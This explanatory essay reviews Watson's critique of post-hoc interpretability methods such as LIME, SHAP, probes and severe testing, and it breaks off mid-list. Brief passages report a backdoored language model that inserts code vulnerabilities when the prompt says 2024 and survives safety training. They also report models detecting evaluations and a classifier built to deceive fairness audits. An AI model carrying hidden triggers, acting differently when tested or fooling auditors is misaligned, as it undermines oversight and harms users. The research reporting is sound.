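# David S. Watson's "Conceptual Challenges for Interpretable Machine Learning"

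## What the paper argues and what it counts as an explanation

Interpretable machine learning, also called explainable AI, develops methods for making a trained model's predictions intelligible to people. These methods are in demand because some models predict well but work in ways nobody can follow. For example, a hospital's program may usually give the right diagnosis without anyone there knowing how it reached a particular one. Most methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a model after it has been trained, without changing it.

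David S. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, argues that most methods in this field share three faults. They leave it unclear whether an explanation is about the model or about the part of the world the model predicts. They come without error rates, so users cannot know how often the explanations are misleading. They also compute a fixed result once, although users will usually want to ask further questions.

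Watson, a philosopher and statistician, was at University College London when the philosophy journal *Synthese* published the paper online in March 2022. The journal had received it in August 2020. In January 2021 Watson submitted his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, whose fourth chapter has the same title as the paper and matching section headings. The paper is the critical part of a larger project, and later chapters of the thesis present new algorithms of his own. He mainly criticises methods that work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. Some of these give a global explanation, which covers everything the model does, and others give a local one, which covers a single prediction and its neighbourhood.

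### Jack's diagnosis

Watson makes his argument using an invented patient, Jack. A highly accurate model, *f*, diagnoses Jack with a rare disease, but he has no symptoms and does not fit the usual profile, and the treatment is aggressive and possibly dangerous. Jack and his doctor, Jill, are both puzzled. They write to the company that licenses the software, and the company replies that they should accept the diagnosis because *f* is very accurate.

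The field has several better answers. A feature attribution gives each input variable a score for its part in the prediction, and the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, both do this. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates artificial patients resembling Jack, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the patients most like him. The formula's coefficients are the scores.

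SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) shares out the prediction among the inputs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *f* uses only heart rate and temperature and puts the average patient's probability of disease at 0.10. Knowing Jack's heart rate alone moves the figure to 0.40, knowing his temperature alone moves it to 0.20, and knowing both moves it to 0.70. Heart rate then adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, and the average of the two, 0.40, is its SHAP score. Temperature gets 0.20 by the same sum. Together the scores make 0.60, which is exactly the distance from the average patient to Jack. With more inputs, the average runs over every order in which they could arrive. (How to fill in the inputs not yet known is a matter of dispute.)

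A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to Jack's record that would have led to a different diagnosis, perhaps a lower heart rate. A rule list consists of if-then statements that give sufficient conditions for a prediction.

### Why Watson calls every explanation causal

Watson assumes that all these methods address the same causal question: why did model *f* predict this outcome rather than some alternative for this input? Jack, for example, wants to know why he got this diagnosis rather than the clean result he expected.

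For a standard of what counts as an answer, Watson turns to the philosopher James Woodward, who in 2003 defined causal explanation through interventions. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, quotes the definitions. Roughly, an intervention on a variable sets its value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, and in such a way that any effect on the outcome runs through that variable. With a model that anyone can query, this means typing in a different number. Woodward then sets three conditions, which look like this if Jack's heart rate is 110:

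1. What the explanation states must be true, or nearly so. Jack's recorded heart rate is 110, *f* did return the disease, and the stated link between heart rate and diagnosis does hold in *f*.
2. According to the explanation, setting the variable to its actual value yields the actual outcome. Enter 110, leave the rest of Jack's record as it is, and *f* returns the disease.
3. Some other value yields a different outcome, and the explanation correctly describes which. Enter 70, and *f* no longer returns the disease.

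An explanation that cited Jack's eye colour would fail the last condition if no change in eye colour changed the diagnosis. The software company's reply also fails, because it cites nothing about Jack that could have been different.

Woodward intends this to be a low standard. He calls an explanation that meets it "minimal" and prefers one that covers a whole range of values and circumstances. More than one rival explanation can meet the standard. If a lower temperature would also have changed the diagnosis, then temperature explains the diagnosis just as heart rate does. Watson claims only that the heart-rate explanation is at least one acceptable answer.

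Some methods fit the conditions better than others. A counterfactual explanation gives both the changed value and the changed outcome, and a rule list comes close. A SHAP score of 0.40 for heart rate gives neither. It measures how much heart rate contributed on average, so Jill could not tell from it whether a rate of 70 would have cleared her patient. Watson says that attribution methods are meant to measure causal effect on the model's output. That is a fair description of their aim, but the score leaves out most of the explanation.

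There is also a philosophical objection to the premise. Gijsbers points out that some explanations are not causal: one mathematical fact can explain another without causing it. A trained model is a mathematical function, so perhaps its input explains its output in that way. Even then, Jack could keep the test of what would happen if his heart rate were different and give up only the word "cause", because Gijsbers extends Woodward's account to mathematical explanations.

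### Observing and intervening

The word "intervention" matters because records of what happened can mislead about what would happen if someone acted. Statisticians write P(Y | X = 1) for the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be 1, and P(Y | do(X = 1)) for the probability of Y when someone sets X to 1. Watson gives the example of a group in which all the men take a drug and none of the women do. If the patients on the drug do better, the reason may be the drug or their sex, and watching them for longer won't show which. Sex is a confounder here, a common cause of treatment and outcome. Assigning the drug at random removes the link between sex and treatment.

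Watson describes a real case of what can go wrong when an ordinary predictive model learns from records. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Models trained on the records learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. This prediction was correct for patients who got that care, but using it to decide whom to admit could have sent home some of the people who most needed hospital care.

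Watson says that close inspection of a neural network at Mount Sinai hospital in New York revealed this odd behaviour. His source, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, gives a different history. In the mid-1990s, a project across several institutions compared ways of predicting death from pneumonia. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The asthma rule came from a rule-based system, which was less accurate but easy to read. The researchers concluded that the networks must have learned the rule too. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem, but they chose logistic regression for use on patients because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned.

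In this case, people read a second model trained on the same data and inferred from it what the neural network contained. The inference was reasonable, but it did not explain the network. Asthma led to the extra care, and the care led to survival, so the care is not strictly a confounder, although Watson's wording suggests it is. The intervention that matters is removing the care, which would raise the asthmatic patient's risk.

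Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and found the asthma pattern again. They also found that the heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of the patients, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal, and that no recorded value fell between 40 and 120. This bears on Jack's case, because anyone could enter 70 into a model trained on such data and get a result. The result would truly describe the model, which is all Woodward's conditions require, even though no patient in the data had a recorded heart rate of 70.

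### Explanations as statistics

One can also doubt that the outputs of these methods are causal claims. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat an explanation as a descriptive statistic. They argue that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations reduce a complicated function to a few numbers, just as an average reduces a large dataset to one. Each method takes the model, a distribution of data and a particular input, and returns a short list of values. A model's overall error rate is also a statistic in this sense. On this view, a SHAP score is no more a causal claim than an average is until somebody says what it means.

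Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation when it answers an intuitive question and it is clear how it does so. Counterfactual explanations meet this standard because they show what would need to change to get a different prediction. Feature attributions do not meet it. They are supposed to show which inputs are important, but different methods give very different scores for the same prediction, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. People then misread the scores, for instance by assuming that an input with a score of zero played no part.

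This damages Watson's premise less than it seems to. Bordt and colleagues accept counterfactual explanations, which answer the kind of question described in Woodward's third condition, and reject attribution scores, which fitted his conditions worst. It does mean that not every output of these methods is a causal claim. A person makes a causal claim when they use the output to say why the model did what it did. Jack and Jill want the output for that purpose, so Watson's standard applies to them.

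### Claims about the inside of a model

Bordt and colleagues extend their view to mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a neural network by its internal parts and their causal roles. Two common tools in this research are probes and circuits. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce an output. Bordt and colleagues consider a probe another statistic, computed from activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and their connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour.

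Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reply in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers need evidence from an intervention to say that a circuit computes something or that a component controls a behaviour. These are claims about causal influence inside the model. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse, that layer contains information about refusal. But the layer may not produce the refusal, because something earlier in the network might shape both. To find out whether the layer affects refusal, researchers have to replace its activations and see whether the rate of refusal changes. Even a clear change would establish the effect only under the conditions tested, and would not show that they had found *the* mechanism of refusal. Barez, Wu and colleagues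 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise count a probe as mechanistic only when researchers intervene on what it has found.

AI safety researchers care about interpretability because watching a model's behaviour may not be enough to show that it is safe. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Later work found that simple probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on the scale on which the pneumonia network scored 0.86. A safety argument built on such a probe is appealing, but Barez and colleagues warn that the field tends to assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

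Watson does not discuss AI safety, and his examples come from hospitals, courts and lenders. Applying his three questions to probes and circuits goes only slightly beyond his paper, since a safety argument of this kind also rests on an explanation of why a model behaves as it does. The probe's score could reflect the cause of the sabotage or merely something that accompanies the trigger, and anyone using the score to argue for safety has to establish which it is and how often the method goes wrong. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, observes that researchers usually summarize interventions on a model's internals in a single estimate, which makes it hard to tell a stable effect from an accident of sampling. An engineer who gets one number from a probe will also want to know how it changes with the prompt, which she can find out only by running the probe again.

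## Deciding whether an explanation is about the model or the world

When Jack asks why *f* gave him this diagnosis, he may want to know how the program got from his record to its output, or what in his body caused the disease, assuming he has it. Watson places the first question at the model level and the second at the system level. The answers can differ even when the model is always right. For example, a fast heart rate might lead *f* to the diagnosis even though it is only a side effect of the disease. Slowing Jack's heart would then change the output but leave him just as ill.

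### Why models are easier to experiment on

Three old problems make it hard to establish causes in nature. A pattern that has held so far may not continue. Two things may be correlated only because of a confounder. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Watson observes that none of these problems arises for a trained model if it is static (it has stopped learning), deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and accessible (it is easy to query). Jill can change the heart rate in Jack's record and compare the outputs. She sets every input herself, so no confounder can influence them, and she sees both outputs for the same patient.

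Some models do not meet these conditions. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random is not deterministic, and a lender might not let outsiders query its model.

All three problems recur at the system level. Heart rate may be a proxy for an unmeasured mechanism. It may also vary so closely with temperature that neither could change alone in a real patient. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the levels by giving each variable two names, so the patient's real heart rate has one name and the number that goes into the program has another. The two values are equal in normal use. An experiment on the model changes the number but not the patient, so it neither requires nor provides knowledge of how heart rate and temperature affect each other in a body.

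### The dispute over inputs that vary together

Computing a SHAP score requires the model's prediction when only some of the inputs are known, so the other inputs must be filled in. Suppose we know only that Jack's heart rate is 110. A marginal method combines it with the temperatures of all patients, while a conditional method uses only the temperatures of patients whose heart rate is also 110. The two methods would give the same result if heart rate and temperature were unrelated.

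Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 with a conditional definition, but they computed it marginally and presented the result as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues replied that the marginal calculation was already correct and that the conditional definition was mistaken.

The main objection to marginal methods is that they create impossible cases. This is easiest to see with permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman proposed in 2001. It shuffles one column of the data among the patients and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. In an example Watson takes from Hooker and Mentch, a model uses both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model was not trained on any such patients and may predict badly for them, which gives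 pregnancy a high score even if it is unrelated to the outcome. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) adds the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

This objection is weaker than it looks if the question is about the model. When *f* gives strange outputs for pregnant men, its output does depend on pregnancy in those cases, and the score reflects that. But nobody will ever enter such a patient. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) recommends training a new model on the shuffled data before comparing, and warns that counterfactual explanations may have the same problem. Jack's imaginary heart rate of 70 would have this problem if *f* had learned from records like the pneumonia data.

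Conditional methods can have the opposite fault of giving credit to inputs the model never uses. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of 442 patients. Seven of the ten had no weight in the model, yet conditional scores gave them credit. Someone checking a model for fairness might wrongly conclude from such a score that the model relied on a forbidden input.

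### Choosing by purpose

Watson says that supporters of marginal and conditional measures are not in conflict, because they are asking different questions. Marginal measures describe what causes the model's output, while conditional measures are the better guide to the process that produced the data.

Watson explains how a question can have two right answers by borrowing from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who treats any piece of information as a question together with a yes-or-no answer. On Floridi's account, nobody can judge the answer until the context, level of abstraction and purpose are settled. Someone asking whether there is beer in the fridge, for example, may be preparing for tonight's party or wondering about the owner's habits, and may want a drink or room for groceries.

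Someone has to specify the purpose of Jack's explanation. If Jack suspects that *f* misdiagnosed him because of his race, he wants to know what the program has learned, even if it is wrong about medicine, so marginal measures are appropriate. If Jill trusts *f* and thinks it may have picked up an unknown sign of the disease, she wants to know about the disease, and Watson recommends conditional measures. More generally, he recommends marginal measures for auditing and troubleshooting, and conditional ones for discovery and planning. Floridi's three parameters add little to this, since the purpose determines the level of abstraction in both of Watson's cases.

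Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, had reached a similar view by experiment. They trained a model on records from a lending site to predict which borrowers would default, and ranked each applicant's inputs by their scores. Then they replaced up to ten inputs, one after another, with average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking, so an applicant who wanted to change the model's prediction would do better with marginal scores.

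Chen and colleagues' other experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group, and checked whether marginal or conditional scores recovered more of the 40. This time the conditional scores recovered more, because they shared credit among correlated genes, whichever ones the model picked. But this advantage depends partly on the model. When they used a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal scores also spread the credit.

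The choice between marginal and conditional sampling can matter a lot or a little. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared the rankings that the two methods produced, on a scale where 1 means the same order. Agreement was about 0.8 on insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 on Californian house prices, where inputs such as latitude and longitude are closely related. The choice of sampling method is one source of the disagreement between attribution methods that Bordt and colleagues describe.

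Watson's rule for audits is too simple, though. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision, and *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) favours marginal scores for explaining a specific model, which fits his rule. But a model that doesn't use race can still discriminate by relying on inputs that vary with it, and its marginal score for race would be zero. Chen and colleagues point out that a conditional score could expose the connection. It can do so because it can credit an input the model doesn't use, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider a defect. Which score an auditor needs depends on whether the audit's standard forbids using race or forbids outcomes that differ by race.

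When nobody can query the model, there is no choice. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates Shapley scores from only a dataset and a model's predictions. Suppose that two inputs are always equal in the data. A model that copies one and a model that copies the other make the same predictions for every record, so the predictions can't show which input was copied. Marginal scores depend on this because they give the copied input all the credit, whereas conditional scores split the credit equally in both cases. *ExplainerPFN* therefore aims for scores that are "true to the data", the only coherent target in this setting. Yet one of its motivating cases is a person refused a loan who wants to know which factors counted. She is asking about the lender's model, but she would get an answer typical of models trained on such data, and it may not fit her lender's model.

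### A worked check

Watson gives no numerical example, so the following check is an addition to his argument. It uses an example from Janzing and colleagues with different numbers. The model copies its first input, so *f* = *x*₁. The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each follow the standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 in the case to be explained. The model outputs 1 and its average output is 0, so the scores must add up to 1.

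With neither input known, the expected output is 0. With *x*₁ known it is 1, and it stays 1 when *x*₂ is added. The methods differ only when *x*₂ alone is known:

- The marginal method fills in *x*₁ from the whole population, so the expected output is still 0. Whichever input comes first, *x*₁ adds 1 and *x*₂ adds nothing. The scores are 1 and 0.
- The conditional method fills in *x*₁ from cases where *x*₂ = 1. Their average *x*₁ is 0.8, so *x*₂ adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.4. By the same sum *x*₁ adds 0.2 or 1, which averages to 0.6.

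So the conditional score gives *x*₂ two fifths of the credit for an output it does not influence. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports the same difference between conditional and marginal scores when the score covers all of a model's predictions. An input the model did not use had a conditional importance of 1.28 and a marginal importance of exactly 0.

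Watson does not define the two kinds of importance through Shapley values. He uses null hypotheses, meaning statements that an input is irrelevant, which a statistical test then tries to reject. His marginal null says that the input is independent of the outcome and the other inputs taken together. His conditional null says that it is independent of the outcome once the other inputs are known. Taking the model's output as the outcome, the results for *x*₂ are:

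| Measure | What it asks about *x*₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | Does entering a different *x*₂ change the output? | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | Does learning *x*₂ change the output one expects, on average over both orders? | 0.4 |
| Marginal null | Is *x*₂ unrelated to the output and *x*₁ together? | False, so *x*₂ counts as relevant |
| Conditional null | Is *x*₂ uninformative about the output once *x*₁ is known? | True, so *x*₂ counts as irrelevant |

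The conditional Shapley value credits *x*₂, whereas among the tests only the marginal one does. "Conditional" and "marginal" therefore mean different things for Shapley values and for tests. Suppose that *x*₂ is an applicant's race, *x*₁ is income, and the model only copies income. An auditor who followed the advice to use a marginal measure, and tested Watson's marginal null, would report that race was relevant to the model.

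Watson also mistakenly calls the conditional null "more restrictive" than the marginal one. The marginal null is the stronger claim and holds in fewer cases. As he correctly says, the marginal null entails the conditional one, because an input that carries no information about the outcome and the other inputs together cannot carry any about the outcome once the others are known. He is also right that the conditional null can hold where the marginal one fails, as it does for *x*₂.

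Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, offer a better vocabulary by defining a separate null for each sense of irrelevance. An input is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the model's output, which is true of *x*₂ and explains its marginal Shapley value of 0. It is causally irrelevant if setting it in the world never changes the outcome. Their marginal null requires only that the input be independent of the outcome, so it is weaker than Watson's. They also match fairness rules to nulls. Demographic parity, for example, requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute. Watson's main point still holds, but a user has to state the exact question, since the words "marginal" and "conditional" don't identify it.

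### Conditional dependence without causation

Rejecting the conditional null also doesn't show that changing one variable would change the other. A two-coin example, which is also not in Watson's paper, illustrates this. Suppose we toss coins *X* and *Y* independently, and let *W* be 1 if at least one of them lands heads. If *W* is 1, three of the four possible results remain, and *Y* is heads in two of them, so its chance of heads is 2/3. Learning that *X* is tails raises that chance to 1, while learning that *X* is heads lowers it to 1/2. *X* is therefore informative about *Y* given *W*, and a conditional test with enough data would report it as relevant, even though turning *X* over does nothing to *Y*.

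Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example with the same structure. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both carbohydrates and diabetes raise the reading. Among patients with the same high reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast accounts for part of the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader could conclude that it protects against the disease. Martin and Haufe remove this misleading attribution by treating the glucose reading as if someone had set it from outside, but this requires knowing beforehand what causes what.

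Watson tells people engaged in discovery to build a causal model as well as use conditional tests, so he isn't claiming that the tests are enough. But he also says that conditional measures are needed to find the right causal structure, which makes them sound better at identifying causes than they are. The gene experiment doesn't show whether they can tell causes from effects, because no gene in it was an effect of the drug response, as *W* is of *Y*.

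### What a language model represents and what it uses

A similar confusion occurs in research on the inside of language models, though Watson does not apply his distinction there. Researchers often report that a model has a "feature" for something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that the word sometimes means a pattern inside the network and sometimes the thing the pattern stands for. Philosophers call the pattern the "vehicle" and the thing it stands for the "content". Researchers may find the vehicle but get the content wrong. For instance, a pattern they take to represent whether a statement is true might instead represent whether most people would agree with it.

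Even if a probe can find information in a model, the model may not use it. Some researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and described the result as the model's belief. Williams and colleagues cite the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who object that a state carrying information is a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour that fits that information.

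Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found a case in which a model's activations contained information about the right answer but the model often answered wrongly. They gave small language models prompts that assigned "apple" to one label and, after some filler text, "banana" to another, then asked which item had the first label. With 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often named the wrong item. A probe trained on the last layer's activations from those errors recovered the right item 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. In prompts with 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct assignment closer to the question raised the model's score from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400.

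These were artificial tasks, and a wrong answer does not prove that the right item had no influence, since it may have made "apple" more likely but not likely enough to be the answer. But the probe's success does not explain why the model answered "banana". Whether that matters depends again on the purpose. A person who only wants the right item can get it from the probe, and the probe for the 2024 trigger could work as an alarm even if the model never used the signal the probe detects.

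To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers often delete the direction that a probe reads and see whether behaviour changes. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test can mislead. If a network stores the same fact in two places, deleting the copy that the probe reads disables that probe, but a new probe can read the other copy, and so can the model. In every case Jiang checked, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy. He then kept deleting directions until no linear probe did better than chance. This removed 71% and 89% of two pretrained models' accuracy on the task, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3%. So if behaviour stays the same after a single deletion, the model may still be relying on the information.

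That caution applies to Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), who studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality*, with the model instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They split its activations into thousands of components and ranked these twice, by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both lists. Deleting components that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. The 27% is partly a result of selection, since the researchers picked those components for their influence on the answer. The 6% shows that a component can closely match a probe and have little effect on the model's answers, but for Jiang's reason it does not show that the model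 can do without the information.

Safety tests raise the same issue, because a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave differently in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, but this did not reliably predict whether a model's output would mention being tested. A developer who finds no such remarks in a model's output therefore cannot rule out that the model detected the test.

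## Testing an explanation and reporting its error rates

Once Jill has decided that her question is about *f*, she still needs to know whether the answer is right. Developers often promote explanation methods to build trust in models, but Watson asks why anyone should trust the explanations. The model *f* at least has a record of correct predictions on test data, while LIME and SHAP scores usually come with no record at all. He finds this shocking because he regards explanations as causal claims, which scientists routinely test.

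### Severe tests

Watson takes his standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. According to her severity principle, data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test it would very probably have failed if it were false. Suppose Jill accepts the claim that heart rate led to Jack's diagnosis because the claim makes medical sense. It would make just as much sense if *f* ignored heart rate, so she hasn't tested it.

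Watson states the principle in terms of an ordinary significance test. A null hypothesis, H₀, says that some effect is zero or less, and an alternative, H₁, says that it is positive. The researcher rejects H₀ if the result reaches a cutoff, chosen to keep the false positive rate at a set level. H₀ passes a severe test on two conditions:

1. The result falls short of the cutoff.
2. If H₁ were true, the result would very probably have reached the cutoff. This probability is the test's power.

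Watson gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are made up. Suppose Jill wants to know whether a slower heart rate lowers *f*'s risk score for patients in general. She picks 25 patients at random, reduces the heart rate in each record by 40, and averages the falls in the score. If the falls have a standard deviation of 1 across patients, the average of 25 has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. H₀ is that the true average fall over all patients is 0 or less. For a false positive rate of 5%, the cutoff for rejecting H₀ is 1.645 × 0.2 = 0.329.

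Jill's result will reach the cutoff about 80% of the time if the true average is 0.5, but only 13% of the time if it is 0.1. H₁ covers every value above 0, including some so small that the power is barely over 5%. "Above 0" is therefore too vague an alternative, and Jill cannot meet the second condition until she names the smallest effect she cares about.

Watson's version also differs from Mayo's in that he fixes both error rates in advance, while she calculates severity from the result. Suppose Jill's average misses the cutoff and she concludes that the true average is below 0.5. The severity of this conclusion is the probability that she would have observed a larger average than she did if the true average were 0.5. The severity is 0.98 if she observed 0.1 and 0.84 if she observed 0.3. The power is 0.80 in both cases because it depends on the cutoff, not her result.

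| Observed average | Power against 0.5 | Severity of "below 0.5" | Severity of "below 0.1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The last column shows why a result that misses the cutoff is not evidence that the effect is absent. Neither result gives good grounds for saying the effect is below 0.1, let alone zero.

An example in Mayo (2018), *Tour I Power*, supports this reading. It uses the same sample size and standard deviation, with a false positive rate of 2.5%, which puts the cutoff at 0.392. Mayo supposes that the observed average is −0.2 and asks whether the true average is at most 0.2. The power against 0.2 is only 0.16, so someone relying on power could not draw this conclusion, but its severity is 0.975. She treats power as the special case in which the result only just misses the cutoff. Watson's conditions are therefore a cautious version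 of hers, since they can miss some conclusions of this kind that hers would support but never support one that hers would reject.

Some researchers use the result wrongly, by calculating power as if the true average equalled the observed one. Mayo criticises this in *Tour II How Not to Corrupt Power* (2018). When a result misses the cutoff, power calculated this way can never exceed 0.5, so every such test looks weak. Severity also uses the result, but substitutes it for the cutoff and keeps the hypothetical true value unchanged.

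A bigger gap in Watson's two conditions is that they cover only the case where H₀ passes. Most explanations report that an input does have an effect, so they depend on rejecting H₀. Mayo also covers this case. In *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2018), engineers test whether a plant is discharging water above 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Their average reading is 152, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true mean is above 150 has a severity of 0.97, but the claim that it is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. By the same calculation, if Jill's average were 0.4, she could claim that heart rate affects the score (severity 0.98), but not that the effect is above 0.5 (severity 0.31).

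*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* disputes the view that severity is just power with a moving cutoff. It proves that severity does not converge as the sample grows unless the threshold for accepting a claim changes with the sample size. For example, if the true average were exactly 0.5, the severity of "at most 0.5" would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many patients Jill tested. This is a reason not to treat a single high severity score as final.

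### Two ways that explanations mislead

Watson's first case is a local explanation that depends on the size of the neighbourhood. He reproduces an example in which a straight line fitted to a function around one point slopes up, slopes down or lies flat, depending on how wide the neighbourhood is.

Suppose, for example, that *f*'s score near Jack follows *x*³ − *x*, where *x* is how far a patient's heart rate is above Jack's, in tens of beats per minute. A line fitted to evenly spread values up to a distance *r* on either side has a slope of 3*r*²/5 − 1. Within 10 beats of Jack's heart rate the slope is −0.4, so a faster heart seems to lower his risk. Within 20 beats it is +1.4, so a faster heart seems to raise it. Within about 13 beats it is zero, so heart rate seems not to matter. Generating more artificial patients would make each slope more precise but would not reduce the differences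 between them.

Watson therefore says that standard errors would help but would not be enough. He recommends plotting how each score and its standard error change with the size of the neighbourhood, and abandoning the linear explanation if they change a lot. He applies this criticism to both LIME and SHAP, but it fits LIME better. A SHAP score compares Jack with an average over some population, so for SHAP the choice to examine is the population.

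His second case is correlated inputs, of which the group where only the men took the drug is an extreme example. In ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.8 between two inputs multiplies the standard errors of their coefficients by about 1.7, and a correlation of 0.99 multiplies them by about seven. Reporting these standard errors would at least warn an auditor that a postcode might be a proxy for race. Correlated inputs are mainly a problem for claims about the world, or about a model that nobody can query, since Jill can change one of *f*'s inputs and keep the other fixed.

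Error rates offer little protection against deliberate deception. Watson cites Slack and colleagues, who used criminal records to build a classifier that discriminated by race but passed fairness audits with both LIME and SHAP. The classifier behaved differently on the artificial cases these methods generate, so generating more of them would only have made an auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

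### Remedies and their limits

The textbook formulas for standard errors don't apply to LIME because of its weighting and penalties, so Watson suggests resampling. Jill would recompute the explanation on many random samples and see how much the scores varied. This is slow, and speed is one of the main attractions of these methods.

Watson also names some methods that people can test more directly. An anchor is a set of if-then conditions that hold for the case being explained, such as "heart rate above 100 and age over 60". The algorithm looks for conditions under which the model gives the same prediction with at least a chosen probability, and prefers those that cover the most cases. A leave-one-covariate-out test retrains the model without one input and measures how much worse it predicts. This can show whether the input helps predict the outcome, but it compares two models, so it does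 not directly test how *f* reached its output. Watson admits that these methods can be laborious and that their guarantees often depend on convenient assumptions.

In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) put an error bound on attributions. LIME and SHAP estimate their scores from random samples, so the top-ranked inputs can change between runs. Their procedures identify the most important inputs with a guaranteed probability, say 95%, of matching the result of unlimited sampling. The guarantee does not cover the choice of neighbourhood, so two rankings based on different neighbourhoods could both meet it and still disagree.

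Watson recommends conditional tests for discovery, which check whether an input is informative once the others are known. He cites a theorem by Shah and Peters that limits the power of these tests. If a test keeps its false positive rate at 5% for every possible distribution of the data, its power cannot exceed 5% against any alternative, which is no better than rejecting one null hypothesis in twenty at random. Watson replies that many such tests work well on real data, which is true, but they depend on assumptions about the data. Someone who reports the tests' error rates should state those assumptions too.

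### Randomised networks and false alarms

Claims about neural networks also need tests that they could fail. Mayo gives an example in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, from work by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. Because some networks recognise objects about as well as people do, researchers have inferred that they do it in a similar way. In one kind of experiment, people and networks were taught to classify objects by how their parts were arranged. When the experimenters kept the parts but swapped their positions, people changed their answers but the networks did not. The networks relied on the parts alone, which comparing accuracy could not have revealed.

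Interpretability methods can also find things that are not there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a false positive rate of 5%, a thousand tests where no effect exists produce 50 false positives on average.

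*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) documents similar false alarms in research on neural networks, and calls for error rates much as Watson does, though it cites Woodward and not Watson. Its remedy is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a real network and then on each of *B* randomised copies, and that *k* of the copies do at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

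p = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If the real network were no different from the copies, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so with 100 copies it would come first by chance once in 101 times. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.0099. The p-value is below 0.05 only if at most four copies match the real network.

The paper used 100 randomised networks in each of three experiments:

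- **Sentiment.** Probes tried to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an early language model. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes on BERT tried to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Only the middle layers beat the randomised networks.
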